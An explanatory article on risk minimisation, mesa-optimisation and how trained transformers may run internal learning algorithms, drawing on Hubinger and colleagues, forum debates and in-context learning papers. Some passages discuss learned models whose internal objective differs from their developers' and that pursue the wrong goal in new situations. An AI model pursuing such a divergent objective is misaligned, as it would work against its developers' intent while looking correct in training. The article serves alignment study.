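# Risk minimisation inside learned models, and the difference between a model's objective and its policy

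## Loss, risk and policy

In machine learning, developers choose a measure of error, collect examples, and run an algorithm that searches for a program by adjusting a large set of numbers until the error on the examples is small. Statisticians call the average error a risk, and they call the search risk minimisation. The resulting program is usually a neural network, and it may itself carry out a similar procedure, estimating how badly each available option would turn out and taking the one with the lowest estimate. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation for this kind of learned optimisation. It matters for safety because the network's criterion may differ from the one its developers intended, so the network can do very well by its own criterion while doing badly by theirs.

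### Loss and expected risk

A loss is a number that scores one answer in one case. Zero means a perfect answer, and larger numbers mean worse ones. For example, a spam filter receives an email x and outputs a label h(x), while the correct label is y. Under the 0-1 loss, the simplest choice, a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. If the answer is a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, developers often use the squared error (y − h(x))², under which one miss of ten degrees adds as much loss as a hundred misses of one degree. Developers choose the loss, and their choice can change which rule is best.

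One email is no test of a filter. The expected risk of a rule h is its average loss over the true distribution of cases, meaning every case that could come up, weighted by how often it does:

R(h) = E[loss(h(x), y)]

Under the 0-1 loss, the expected risk is the probability of an error, so a filter with an expected risk of 0.03 mislabels 3% of emails in the long run. "Risk" is a statistical term here and does not imply danger. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes this sense from safety risk in a footnote, and the two are easy to confuse in discussions of AI.

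Even the best rule may have a risk well above zero, because the input may not determine the answer. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 m tall are men, the best guess at that height is "man", and it is wrong 40% of the time. Suppose that half of a population is 1.70 m tall and the other half 1.60 m, and that 20% of the shorter half are men. The rule "man at 1.70, woman at 1.60" then has an expected risk of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, which is the lowest possible for a rule that uses height alone. Guessing "man" for everybody gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60.

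The Bayes rule achieves the lowest possible risk, called the Bayes risk. For each input, it gives the answer with the lowest expected loss given that input. Under the 0-1 loss, this is the most probable label. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) follows the standard practice of splitting any other rule's excess over the Bayes risk into approximation, estimation and optimisation errors.

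### Learning from a sample

Anyone who knew the figures 60% and 20% could write down the Bayes rule for the height example at once, with no learning involved. A learner does not know them. The expected risk is an average over a distribution that nobody has access to, including all the cases that nobody has yet seen, and so the learner cannot compute it for any rule at all. What the learner does have is a list of n cases with their correct answers, the training set. The empirical risk is the average loss over that list:

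R_emp(h) = (1/n) × [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

*Advances in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that people outside learning theory often say "loss function" when they mean the empirical risk, so a report that a model's "training loss" fell refers to its average loss over the training cases.

Empirical risk minimisation is the principle of choosing, from the available rules, the one with the lowest empirical risk. It uses empirical risk, which can be computed, in place of expected risk, the quantity that matters. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik stated it as a general principle of induction and pointed out that two much older methods, least squares and maximum likelihood, are instances of it.

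The substitution can go wrong. Suppose the training set for the height example contains five people of 1.70 m. Although most people of that height are men, women will outnumber men among those five about 32% of the time by chance. If there are three women and two men, empirical risk minimisation picks "woman" for that height, with an apparent error of 40%. The true error is 60%, so the learner has picked the worse answer and underestimated its error. With 101 people of that height, the chance of a female majority falls to about 2%.

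More data helps, then, but how much data is enough depends on how many rules the learner can choose from. The more rules there are, the likelier it is that one of them fits the sample by luck. At the extreme is a lookup table that stores every training case with its answer and outputs "not spam" for everything else: its empirical risk is zero and it has learned nothing. Vapnik's condition for the principle to work is that the empirical risk approaches the expected risk for all the available rules at once, and not merely for one rule fixed in advance. He measured the richness of a set of yes-or-no rules by the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way, which for a straight line dividing points on a plane is three. When the sample is large relative to that number, low empirical risk implies low expected risk with high probability. When it is small, even a perfect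 score on the training set guarantees nothing. (Large neural networks often do better on new cases than bounds of this type would lead one to expect, and the bounds do not explain why.)

In practice developers check by holding back some cases as a test set. They fit the rule on the rest, the training set, and then measure its average loss on the test set. Vapnik reports such a test for a five-layer neural network that read handwritten and printed digits from the US mail. Its developers trained it by minimising the empirical risk on 9,709 examples. It got 5.1% of predictions wrong on a test set of 2,007 examples, compared with roughly 2.5% for people.

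A test score is also an empirical risk, though a fairer one than the training score, and it relies on the standard theory's assumption that training and future cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as a field where this assumption fails, because chemists can afford to test only a few compounds and choose them by hand, so the labelled compounds are not a representative sample. A rule with a low risk on one distribution may have a high risk on another, and neither the training set nor a test set drawn in the same way would reveal this.

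### From prediction to action

Some mistakes are usually worse than others, so statisticians give each combination of decision and true state its own loss, in a table that *Machine Learning Construction* (2019) calls a loss matrix. Suppose that deleting a genuine email has a loss of 20, letting spam through has a loss of 1, and handling an email correctly has a loss of 0. If an email has a 0.9 probability of being spam, deleting it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, while delivering it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Delivering it is therefore the better decision, even though it is probably spam. With these losses, deletion is better only when the probability of spam exceeds 20/21, or about 95%.

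A spam filter's decision depends separately on how likely an email is to be spam and how bad each kind of mistake is. Two filters could assign each email the same probability of being spam and still handle the same inbox differently, because they are set to give different weights to blocking a legitimate email and letting spam through.

A policy is a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. The filter's policy is very simple, since it handles each email in isolation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions, an agent acts, receives a new observation, and acts again. Each step brings a reward, a number that is higher for better outcomes. The standard aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is a policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

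V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the action that the policy takes there, and T the last step. This is risk minimisation with the sign turned round. If the cost of a step is its reward times minus one, the policy with the highest expected reward is the policy with the lowest expected cost, and the literature moves between the two ways of speaking without comment.

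Acting differs from prediction in that actions affect which situations come next. A chess program's moves affect which positions it will have to play, whereas a spam filter's labels have little or no effect on which emails arrive. The average in the formula is therefore over a distribution that depends on the policy, and two policies with the same reward may face quite different situations. The average also depends on how the environment responds to each action, which, as Murphy notes, the agent usually does not know. An agent that compares actions before taking one has to estimate what each would lead to. The average loss of an option under the agent's own beliefs is its subjective expected loss, which can differ from its true expected loss.

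### Training a network and running it

A neural network computes its output in layers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, builds one small enough to describe in full. It classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer computes four weighted sums of those values, adds a constant to each, and replaces any negative result with zero. The second layer does the same with those four results. The last layer turns four numbers into ten, which serve as the probabilities that the image shows each digit from 0 to 9. Computing the output from the input in this way is called a forward pass. The network's 3,210 multipliers and constants are called its weights, and they alone determine which output it gives for each input. The network classifies more than 80% of the digits correctly.

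Somebody, or something, has to find those weights. Outer training is the process that sets them, and it nearly always works by gradient descent. The weights start as random numbers. The training program runs forward passes on a small batch of examples (64 images at a time, for the digits), compares the outputs with the correct answers, and computes the average loss J. It then works out, for each weight θ, whether a slight increase would raise or lower J, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

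θ → θ − ε × ∂J/∂θ

where ε is a small step size. Then it takes another batch and repeats. A method called backpropagation makes this affordable. For a network with a million weights, nudging each weight separately to see what happens would take about a million forward passes per step, and backpropagation gets all the slopes from one forward pass and one backward sweep.

This is empirical risk minimisation over weights, but gradient descent may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point, depending on where it starts. Hanada shows this with a toy network that has only four cases to learn. From random starting weights, training gives a good result about once in three or four attempts. Outer training therefore produces weights that score well on the training objective, the loss or reward that it optimises, but not necessarily as well as possible.

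The same loop trains agents, with rewards in place of correct answers. Language models generally go through both kinds of training, first learning to predict the next fragment of text and later receiving rewards for whole responses.

When training stops, the weights stay fixed. Using the network takes only forward passes, with no correct answers to compare against, no loss and no adjustment. The input and the intermediate numbers in the layers change from one use to the next. A language model runs a forward pass for each fragment of text it writes and adds the fragment to its input, so a long response may take thousands of passes through the same weights. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that once training is over, a model's outputs no longer depend on the training objective. The objective's influence remains only in the weights it helped to select. Developers can resume training later, which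 restarts the loop above.

### Two levels of minimisation

A network with fixed weights can still do a great deal of computation. Hanada shows that a network of simple units can reproduce any logic circuit by building the basic gates one at a time. A large enough network could therefore, in principle, estimate losses and pick the lowest. Whether outer training ever produces such weights is a separate empirical question.

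In the spam filter example, with its losses of 20 and 1, one set of weights might connect telltale words directly to "delete" or "deliver". Another might estimate the probability that an email is spam, calculate an expected loss of 2 for deleting it and 0.9 for delivering it, and deliver it. If the two networks give the same answer on every training email, they have the same empirical risk, so the training loss does not distinguish them.

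The second network involves two minimisations. Outer training minimised an average loss over possible weights, and finished before anyone used the filter. The network itself minimises an expected loss over two possible actions for each email, using fixed weights and probabilities that it estimates. A network could also minimise a loss over rules. Given a few worked examples in its input, it could look for the rule that fits them best and apply it to a new case. The costs that the second filter uses are also stored in its weights, but the developers specified only the loss used in training. Costs of 19 and 1 might have produced the same decisions as costs of 20 and 1 on every email in the training set, and would lead to a different decision only on a later email whose probability of being spam fell between 95% and 95.2%.

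## What it means for a trained model to minimise risk itself

One of the two spam filters worked out an expected loss for deleting an email and another for delivering it, and took the option with the smaller loss. A network that does this is an internal risk minimiser: a trained model that, while it runs, estimates the loss of candidate rules or actions and picks the lowest. Its output is

a* = argmin over a in C of L(a; x, θ)

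where x is the input, θ the fixed weights, C the set of candidates, and L the loss that the model estimates for each candidate. "Argmin" means the candidate for which that number is smallest.

The formula describes what a model computes only if the model has four things. The first is data or beliefs about the current case, such as a 0.9 probability that the email is spam. The second is a loss, here 20 for deleting a genuine email and 1 for delivering spam. The third is a set of candidates, here delete and deliver. The fourth is a way of choosing among them, which can be a single comparison when there are two. A network that only estimates the probability of spam has beliefs but no way to turn them into a decision.

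The term mesa-optimiser is wider in one respect, because the objective need not be an average loss. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term to any trained model that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the model represents explicitly. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimiser sits above another optimiser and tunes it, while a mesa-optimiser sits below the training process that produced it. The mesa-optimiser is the network itself running this kind of search, not a small agent inside the network.

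### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that a model behaves as if it minimised some loss. Without restrictions on the loss, this is true of everything. A bottle cap, for example, perfectly minimises a loss that is 0 when it behaves like a bottle cap and 1 otherwise. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve its behavioural objective, and they accept that even a brick arguably has one. The claim becomes informative when the loss is simple and predicts the system's behaviour in new situations. On AXRP, an AI alignment podcast, Evan Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It clearly behaved as if it were trying to win, but he guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics that training had selected because they won games.

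A stronger claim is that, for every input, the model gives the same output as a minimiser with specified beliefs, losses and candidates. One counterexample refutes this claim, but even if it is true, the model may compute its output differently. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that an email is spam and deletes the email if that probability exceeds 20/21. It makes the same decisions as the filter that compares expected losses, although it contains no costs and computes no expected loss. Costs of 40 and 2 give the same threshold as costs of 20 and 1, so someone who knew the filter's output for every email could still infer only the ratio of the two costs.

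The strongest claim is that the network computes with quantities that function as beliefs, losses and candidates, and that its output depends on them in the way the formula describes. A filter that compares losses in this way differs from one that applies a threshold when the available actions change. Suppose an engineer adds a quarantine folder, with a loss of 2 for a genuine email and 0.5 for spam. At a spam probability of 0.9, quarantine has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.9 for delivery and 2 for deletion. The engineer can add the two new losses to the filter that compares losses, and it will use the folder correctly at every probability. The threshold filter has nowhere to enter them, so someone would have to work out new thresholds by hand.

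Labels are a poor guide to what each part does. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "utility" holds the length of the path and a function called "maximizer" returns the minimum, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that the program's objective is the negative of what the label suggests, and that anyone inspecting a network could make the same mistake with tools that show the names of things but not how they work.

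Filan also asked why optimisation should be defined by internal structure when training selects almost entirely on behaviour. Hubinger replied that two models may behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards. Training's other biases, such as a bias towards simple networks, act on internal structure and so affect which of the two models it produces. This is a good reason to want to know the structure. The weaker claims are still useful, though, since a behavioural description that holds up in new situations is often all a user needs.

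### What a model is able to minimise

No model can minimise its true expected risk, since the true distribution of cases is out of its reach. If the input contains worked examples, a network can minimise the empirical risk over those, with all the weaknesses of a small sample. Otherwise it can minimise a subjective expected loss, which weights the loss of each option a in each possible state of the world s by the probability that the model gives to that state:

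Σ p(s | x, θ) × loss(a, s), summed over the states s

Three examples in a model's input may change its probabilities, but the model can also use information its weights carry from millions of earlier training cases.

A model can minimise its subjective loss correctly and still choose the worse action, because the probabilities it uses are wrong. Suppose the filter gives a certain type of email a 0.98 probability of being spam, but only 90% of such emails are spam. It estimates an expected loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 for deleting each one and 0.98 for delivering it, so it deletes them. The true expected losses are 2 and 0.9, so delivering them would be better. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, makes the general point in *Selection vs Control* that a search inside an agent is limited by the agent's model of the world, while the agent's performance depends on the true consequences of its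 actions.

The minimisation itself may also be imperfect. UBC's *11 optimization*, a set of course notes on learning theory, separates out optimisation error, the gap between the sample loss of the rule a learner returns and the lowest sample loss available. Gradient descent usually leaves such a gap, and people still call it an optimiser. It would be odd to hold a network's internal procedure to a higher standard, so "picks the lowest" has to include procedures that only get close to the lowest.

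### Choosing a rule and choosing an action

Hubinger and colleagues count both learning and planning algorithms as optimisers. A learning algorithm searches over candidate rules, and a planning algorithm over candidate actions or sequences of actions.

Suppose a network has to learn a rule from two examples in its input, which pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 5, and then predict the number paired with 10. If the candidate rules all have the form "multiply by w", the average squared error is [(3 − w)² + (5 − 2w)²]/2, which is smallest at w = 2.6, so the answer is 26. If the candidates also include rules that multiply and then add a constant, "double it and add one" fits both examples perfectly, and the answer is 21. The data and the loss are the same in both cases, but the set of candidate rules, which comes from the network's weights, is different.

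A chess-playing network that plans would consider a move, predict the replies, estimate how good the resulting positions are, and repeat this for other moves. Its loss ranks states of the game, whereas the loss of the learner in the example only ranks rules by how well they fit some numbers. Evidence that a network learns from examples in its input is therefore not evidence that it plans, or vice versa. A single system can do both, by inferring from its observations how an unfamiliar environment works and then choosing actions based on that.

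### Search, control and learning

Demski divides optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, score it and try again, and only its final output counts. A control process has one run, in which every step counts and affects the options that remain. He contrasts a standard search algorithm, which is a selection process, with a heat-seeking missile, a controller that may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula without comparing alternative flight paths. A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it. Each move it makes in the real game is final, but it can evaluate thousands of possible moves before making one.

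*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies this to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimisation algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any trained model that steers effectively towards an objective, whether by search, by feedback as a thermostat does, or by memorised strategies. Every mesa-searcher is therefore also a mesa-controller. Mesa-learning occurs when a system trained to perform tasks ends up with a way of learning new ones, with or without search. An internal risk minimiser is a mesa-searcher, or something close to it, if its candidates are actions, and a mesa-learner if they are rules.

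Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy. A commenter on the post suggested saying "competent policy" instead and adding, where necessary, that the policy implements search or learning. Demski responded by requiring that a mesa-controller look beyond its current answer in some sense, which would exclude a system that simply answers each question as well as it can. He had no precise definition of this condition. He also argued that if a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same.

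"Search" is also hard to define. Demski describes a continuum that begins with brute-force search over a large set of strategies, followed by searches that use heuristics, and then methods such as binary search, which exploit the structure of a problem but still go through several possibilities. Calculus finds a solution directly, with meaningful computation but no repetition. Decision trees do less computation, and lookup tables do none. The rule-fitting example can fall at several points on this continuum. A network could test a thousand values of w and keep the best one, or start from a guess and repeatedly adjust it to lower the risk. It could also compute (1 × 3 + 2 × 5)/(1² + 2²) = 2.6 directly, without evaluating any candidates. All of these methods minimise the same empirical risk and give the same answer.

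Demski proposes including the whole continuum without drawing a line. To decide whether a model minimises risk, it seems more useful to ask whether the model represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two, which is another criterion he considers. A model that does this can apply one objective to many situations, including unfamiliar ones. A model without a separate objective might behave badly in one new situation, but there is little reason to expect its errors elsewhere to point in the same direction.

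### Five cases

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when its sensor reads 18. It behaves as if it minimised the difference between the reading and the target, but it only applies the rule "if too cold, heat" and doesn't compare possible actions. A different thermostat might predict the temperature in ten minutes with the heating on and with it off, and choose the setting that came closer to 20. That thermostat would be a very simple internal risk minimiser, even if people in the room couldn't tell the two apart.

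A lookup table can contain exactly the outputs that a minimiser would give, but Hubinger and colleagues don't count it as one, because a model that learns each output independently does no optimising when it runs. Any minimisation took place when somebody filled in the table.

Image classifiers are a less clear case than they look. A digit classifier produces ten probabilities, and the developers' code then picks the digit with the largest. Under the 0-1 loss, that digit also has the lowest expected loss. The system therefore has beliefs, candidates and a choice, but the network has no separate representation of the loss, there are only ten fixed candidates, and the final comparison usually takes place outside the network. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not in general perform optimisation, which seems right for the network itself. The spam filter with explicit costs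 does have a separate loss, but it hardly searches at all because it has only two candidates, and many people would hesitate to call it a mesa-optimiser.

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose machine A has paid out on 3 of 10 pulls and machine B on 6 of 10. An agent that keeps a tally estimates a 0.7 chance of getting nothing from A and 0.4 from B, so it picks B. A good agent also tries each machine several times before settling, because a few pulls are weak evidence. A network with fixed weights can play like this if it carries the tally forward in its internal activity, but it could also follow a simple habit, such as staying with a machine after a win and switching after a loss. Its behaviour can rule out that habit, because after one loss on B the tally-keeping agent would stay, while a network following the habit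 would switch. Other shortcuts might match the tally-keeping agent's choices much more closely.

A language model might be given definitions of new mathematical concepts and asked for a proof about them. The definitions were written after training ended, so the model has to learn, in the everyday sense, from the input as it runs. It is unclear whether it minimises anything, since the input contains no scored examples. It might compare possible steps and keep the promising ones, or it might write each step directly, and a correct proof would not show which it did. Worked examples in the input cause a related difficulty, because a model that does sums better after seeing a few may have inferred only that the task is addition, which it could already do.

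### The dispute over bandit agents

Alignment researchers argued at length about bandit agents after experiments in which trained agents kept improving with their weights fixed. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimisation was common. The disagreement concerns only some of the premises behind that inference.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the result is already predicted by two premises that nobody seriously disputes. The best policy for an unfamiliar set of machines depends on past rewards, and reinforcement learning, when it works, produces a policy close to the best one. An agent that explores and then exploits the best machine is following a policy that depends on its observations, just as an agent playing the video game Pong responds to where the ball is. Shah did not object to saying that the agent learns through changes in its activity. But he rejected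 the further inference from this behaviour that the weights encode a search algorithm, for which he saw roughly zero evidence. Hubinger agreed with him about that.

Hubinger's own argument was more general. Let π* be the best policy for a task, and suppose every reasonably efficient algorithm that comes close to π* has to perform some operation f. If a trained policy π does nearly as well as π*, then either π or gradient descent must have performed f. Gradient descent adjusts the weights for a situation only after the model has acted in it and received its reward, so the model must perform f itself.

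Vladimir Mikulik, who wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger, resisted one use of this argument in his forum comments (*All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). He accepted the step from "the task requires f" to "the model performs f", as long as the conditions exclude a lookup table that gradient descent has filled in beforehand, but he had trouble accepting it when f is "learning". To him, learning suggested a lasting change, which has to reach the agent's next step, and by then gradient descent could have made the same change to the weights. He could not see how anything he would call learning could happen within a single step, and he asked for an example.

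Hubinger gave language modelling as an example, because a model predicting what a person will write next has to work out from the text so far what the person is trying to do. Mikulik conceded the point and supplied the example of the new mathematical definitions. He added that a task may require learning in this sense without requiring a reinforcement learning algorithm inside the model, and the original claim was about such an algorithm.

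Hubinger's argument is sound where its premise holds, and it shows that the model must do at run time whatever work depends on what it has just observed, but it doesn't identify that work. For a bandit, f might be keeping track of how often each machine pays out, and a network could do that and then follow some crude rule. To conclude that the model minimises an estimated loss, one would have to show that no efficient policy can do well without comparing candidates. Nobody in the exchange showed this for bandits, though it is plausible for chess.

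Part of the disagreement was about which kind of model people should worry about. Shah distinguished three: one that behaves badly in new situations in some arbitrary way, one whose bad behaviour in new situations can sensibly be described as pursuing a goal, and one that contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. He thought that readers of the 2019 paper worried mostly about explicit search and should worry instead about models that pursue the wrong goal, whatever their internal mechanism. Mikulik said that he, too, usually meant this by "mesa-optimiser", but admitted that it was not the strict definition. Hubinger kept to the strict definition, which covers only models that mechanistically implement search.

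### When training would favour an internal minimiser

Hubinger and colleagues asked what would make training produce a mesa-optimiser, without claiming that networks of their day were mesa-optimisers. They began with the variety of the task. Noughts and crosses needs no search at run time, because a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. In chess and Go, most positions are new, and the strongest programs in 2019 relied on hand-coded tree search.

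A toy model makes the argument precise. It measures optimisation in bits, one for each halving of the set of possible policies. Outer training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning behaviour, in which case each situation gets only 1/N of the total. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a model that does x bits of optimisation for itself, in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

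(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. An additional bit of internal optimisation is worth its price as long as it costs outer training fewer than N bits. Suppose that P is 1,000 and that f(x) = x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 5, which gives 102.5 bits per situation compared with 100 for tuning alone. With 100 situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits, and the best choice is to spend everything on internal optimisation, which gives about 31.6.

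This result depends mostly on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. In real tasks they share a good deal, and a heuristic that works in a thousand situations needs to be learnt only once. Another assumption is that the effort needed to build an optimiser doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

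Their other main argument concerns compression. A route through a maze with 10,000 two-way junctions takes 10,000 bits to write down turn by turn. A program that finds a path through any maze stays the same length however large the maze is. If training favours models with short descriptions, it might therefore produce the path-finding program, even if it uses only one maze. The resulting model could solve mazes it was not trained on.

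The training setup also affects whether a model learns to optimise internally. Gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it can reach an optimiser only through a series of models that each do a little better than the last, and half of a search procedure may be useless. A penalty on computing time favours heuristics worked out in advance, during training. Memory helps internal optimisation by letting a model store intermediate results and continue from them. Learning to predict people may also help, because people often optimise, and a network that can represent their reasoning could use the same machinery for its own outputs.

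*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the compression argument. The post defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best one, and points out that description length ignores running time. For example, bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, may be the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. A neural network has a fixed computation budget, such as 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and gradient descent optimises the weights for performance within that budget. Search would use computation that could have gone into a better direct policy, and gradient descent's bias towards short descriptions is too weak to make up for this.

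The post leaves some room for search, for instance in randomised mazes, where there may be few regularities for a heuristic to exploit. Its objection also does not apply to control, so a network could still pursue a goal by using feedback. Evolution, the usual example of an optimiser that produced other optimisers, had to specify brains through a limited amount of DNA, which favours compact designs, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly.

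John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the post's definition of search was too narrow. He counts as search any process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and he says efficient searches spend little effort listing and scoring options. People solving hard problems, for example, mostly think about subproblems and analogies. The post's author answered that this definition would include methods that solve equations directly. They disagree here mainly about the meaning of "search". The substantive question is whether training produces one procedure that can serve many objectives or many separate tricks. The argument about computing budgets is weaker against an efficient general procedure than against brute force.

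This argument is also weaker for language models that write out their reasoning. The limit of 50 steps applies to one forward pass, and a long response takes thousands of passes. Because each pass has access to the text so far, the model can write down an option, assess it and move on to another. Hubinger and colleagues expected this type of memory to favour internal optimisation. On AXRP in 2021, Hubinger guessed that most trained systems of the time did not have the internal structure of a mesa-optimiser, but he added that nobody could look inside them well enough to know.

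## Evidence that trained networks do this

Since Hubinger made that guess, researchers have analysed a number of small networks to see what they compute. Most of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a network improves at a task using examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. A language model that improves this way may only be identifying a task it learned in training, so researchers prefer invented problems, usually regression problems with random coefficients. They can calculate the best possible answer to these, and they know that the network was not trained on the same problem. The networks are nearly always transformers, the type behind today's large language models.

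### One gradient step in one layer

Suppose the input contains N examples, each pairing a list of numbers xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, followed by a new x whose answer is missing. A linear rule multiplies each number in x by a coefficient and adds up the results, which gives the prediction w · x. Half the average squared error of the rule on the examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its slope is (1/N) × Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. At w = 0 the slope is −(1/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent from there, with step size η, therefore gives w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input is

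w · x = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, the sum of the products yᵢxᵢ is 2 + 8 = 10 and η/N is 0.2, so the learned slope is 2. The prediction for a new input of 3 is then 6. The same prediction can be reached without calculating the slope. Multiplying the new input by each example's input gives 3 and 6. Using these as weights on the answers 2 and 4 and scaling the total gives 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6.

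An attention layer, the characteristic part of a transformer, can do this calculation. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are fragments of text in a language model and number pairs here. For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by every other token's key, then adds up those tokens' values, each weighted by the corresponding product. If the layer's weights make x the query, xᵢ the keys and yᵢ the values, and scale the total by η/N, the output is the prediction after one gradient step. Standard attention also passes the products through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. The match is exact only for linear attention, which omits softmax.

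One step is a crude way to minimise a risk. The step size of 0.4 happens to suit the two pairs above, but with the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), which follow the same rule, it gives a slope of 4, where the average loss is no lower than at zero. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), which introduced the linear test problems that later work uses, used the average of the products yᵢxᵢ as one of its simple baselines. The best method for those problems is least squares, which reaches the lowest squared error.

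The formula can also be read as a weighted vote, in which examples that resemble the new input count for more. A network can compute this vote without representing a loss or its gradient. Calling the formula gradient descent is informative if that description also predicts what deeper networks do and where they fail.

### What a transformer can represent

Several papers prove that there are weights with which a transformer runs a learning algorithm. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, built such algorithms from four operations that a transformer layer can perform, such as copying numbers from one position to another and multiplying them. With a fixed number of layers, their transformer takes one gradient step on one example. Another construction performs ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared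 size of the coefficients. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the ridge slope is 10/(5 + λ), so raising λ from 0 to 5 reduces the slope from 2 to 1. Shrinking the coefficients helps when the answers are noisy, because the rule then follows the noise less closely.

The one-layer construction above comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). Stacking such layers gives several steps of gradient descent. Placing an ordinary network before the attention layer lets the model fit curves too, because the attention layer then learns a linear rule over transformed inputs.

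In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the list to logistic regression, the Lasso (a relative of ridge regression that sets many coefficients to zero) and gradient descent on a small neural network. Their transformer approximates L gradient steps with L + 1 layers, and its error grows only in proportion to L. They also showed that a single transformer with fixed weights can choose among algorithms. It can fit ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples, test each fit on the rest, and use the one that does best, much as developers split their data into training and test sets.

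These proofs concern what a transformer can represent. A network of simple units can reproduce any logic circuit, so we would expect suitable weights to exist, but the proofs also show how few layers are needed. Akyürek and colleagues note that their results bound the size needed to implement an algorithm, and don't show that a transformer will learn it.

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer to see whether it would learn the weights they had constructed. Each task had its own random coefficients, and the input gave ten examples of ten numbers each. Every training step used fresh tasks, so the layer could not memorise them. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size.

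Different calculations can give similar predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and a layer that used the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. The trained layer and gradient descent also both became much worse on inputs larger than those in training, because the step size is too big for such inputs, as it was for the pair (3, 6). Together, these results are about as strong as evidence can be that training found the algorithm for this one layer.

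The match between trained networks and gradient descent gets weaker with depth. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and instead matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step to make the next step more effective. Matching a five-layer network required tuning ten numbers, two for each layer, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss. The match was weaker still in networks with softmax and other standard transformer components.

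Theory explains the one-layer result. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that one linear attention layer can do no better on linear regression than a single gradient step. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) reached a similar result for predicting the next item in a sequence, under assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Training might still fail to reach the best solution, so *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analysed the training process for a single linear layer, using sequences in which a fixed matrix turns each item into the next. Under one condition on the data, training produces a layer that estimates the matrix and applies the estimate. In general, however, the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem.

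Akyürek and colleagues trained full transformers, the best of which had 16 layers. On noise-free problems with eight unknown coefficients, the squared difference between the network's predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01, whether the network had seen few examples or many. Its predictions were much less similar to those of methods that copy the answers of the nearest examples. With fewer than eight examples, many rules fit perfectly, and the least-squares solution is conventionally the one with the smallest coefficients. The network's predictions matched that solution too. This makes sense because the coefficients in training came from a distribution centred on zero, so small ones were more likely.

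They then added noise to the answers. With noise, the best prediction comes from ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance divided by the coefficient variance. At each noise level they tried, that penalty also best described the network. So a large enough transformer came close to the lowest expected risk available on its tasks. Smaller ones did not. Transformers with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

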